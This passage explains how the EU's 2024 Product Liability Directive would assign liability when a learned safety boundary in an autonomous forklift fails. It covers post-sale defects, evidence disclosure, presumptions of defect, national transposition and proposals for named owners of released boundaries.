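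The case weakens the claim that responsibility is uniquely hard to assign for a learned boundary. The system was conventionally engineered, with a specification and signatures, and responsibility was still spread across designers, managers, regulators, a repair shop and an airline. But the documents also let investigators establish that the limit had gone from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and ask who knew. If the same change had come from retraining a network, they would have found thousands of different weights and no line that contained either number. They could have identified the change only by testing both versions, and only if someone had kept the old one.

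### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union's product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers earlier products.

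The original text of the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) left a gap of one day. The new rules were to apply to products that reached the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old ones covered only products from before that date, so a forklift that reached the market on 9 December would have fallen under neither. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December".

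The directive takes effect through national laws, which all member states had to have in force by 9 December. According to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted theirs by August 2026, and eight more countries, including Germany, had published bills. A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) reports that Germany planned to start on time. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain as showing no known public progress. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company and has to rely on existing national law.

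The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. It does not treat information as a product, so a firm that only supplied recordings or labels would probably not be liable under these rules. The injured worker would claim from the forklift manufacturer, the company that supplied the defective boundary as a component, or both. Either can be liable for the full amount, and the two companies can then divide it between themselves. This deals with the problem of many hands for the worker, who doesn't have to work out which of five groups caused the error.

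Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after the sale. If its purpose is to prevent damage, as with a safety filter, they must also consider its failure to do so. In the preamble, European Union lawmakers explain that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Unpredictability does not excuse manufacturers under the directive, contrary to what Matthias expected.

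### Defects that arise after the sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing update needed for safety, or a substantial modification, as long as the cause is within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates. The forklift could go wrong in several ways:

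- The manufacturer sends an update that shortens the boundary from 5 m to 4 m. The update is within its control, so it cannot use the defence.
- The forklift shortens the boundary itself as it learns. The preamble treats machine-learning algorithms within the manufacturer's control in the same way as updates.
- The boundary stays at 4 m while the brakes wear. The worker can argue that the forklift was defective from the start, because the manufacturer's own rules permitted the wear. If the wear was worse than anyone had foreseen, the case may depend on whether the forklift needed an update to stay safe.
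- The warehouse retrains the boundary without permission. It counts as a manufacturer only if this is a substantial modification and it then puts the forklift back into service.

The last case could leave the worker with a weak claim. The directive uses product safety law's definition of a substantial modification where one exists, and the Machinery Regulation's narrow definition may not cover retraining. The original manufacturer could argue that it never authorised the change. The worker might respond that a forklift whose boundary the owner can shorten is itself defective, or sue the warehouse for negligence under national law.

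The directive does not require manufacturers to issue updates. If a manufacturer supplies an update and the owner fails to install it, the manufacturer is not liable for the missing update.

Manufacturers have another defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew. This defence is the closest the directive comes to recognising a responsibility gap, and member states may restrict it. It would not help the forklift manufacturer, since an afternoon of tests with worn brakes would have revealed the problem. As verification tools improve, fewer errors in learned boundaries will count as undiscoverable.

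### Proving that a boundary was defective

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A worker who has never seen the training data could hardly do this alone, so the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the worker has shown that the claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the worker need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The preamble lists machine learning as an example of such complexity. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

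These rules have worried some businesses. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on when courts should presume a defect.

Under these rules, a manufacturer can also use records of the test conditions and the installed version to try to show that the boundary was sound and that something else caused the accident. A court must presume a defect if the product lacked logging that the law requires. But the Machinery Regulation requires a record of safety decisions only for self-evolving systems. If a frozen network is not self-evolving and keeps no such record, the injured worker has neither that evidence nor a presumption of defect based on its absence.

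The directive covers only harm to people: death, injury, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and loss or corruption of data they don't use for work at all. The owner of a burst industrial tank, a damaged tokamak or a factory that lost power cannot claim under it. Responsibility for many systems that use learned boundaries therefore depends on contracts, insurance, safety regulators and national law.

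### When someone pays but nobody explains

A company can be fully liable without being accountable. The forklift manufacturer might settle with the worker before any court orders it to disclose anything. Even if a court orders disclosure, it limits the order to what the claim requires and can protect trade secrets. The worker gets compensation, but the same 4 m boundary may stay in service in other warehouses. An engineer can also be accountable without being liable, since they may owe colleagues and regulators an explanation for a boundary that was wrong but has not yet hurt anyone.

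The law can press a company to organise this, but the company has to do it. One workable arrangement is to name an owner for each released boundary and attach a short signed statement of the conditions the boundary covers, the error rate the company accepted, the tests the boundary passed and the date of the next check. For the forklift, the statement would begin "4 m, valid for brakes that deliver at least 2 m/s²." Anyone who compared that line with the maintenance rules, which allow braking as weak as 1.6 m/s², would have seen the problem before the accident.

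The owner must be able to refuse a release, take a boundary out of service and see the data behind it. An owner who can only sign off on releases would have little more control than the forklift's driver, and would be just as easy to blame.
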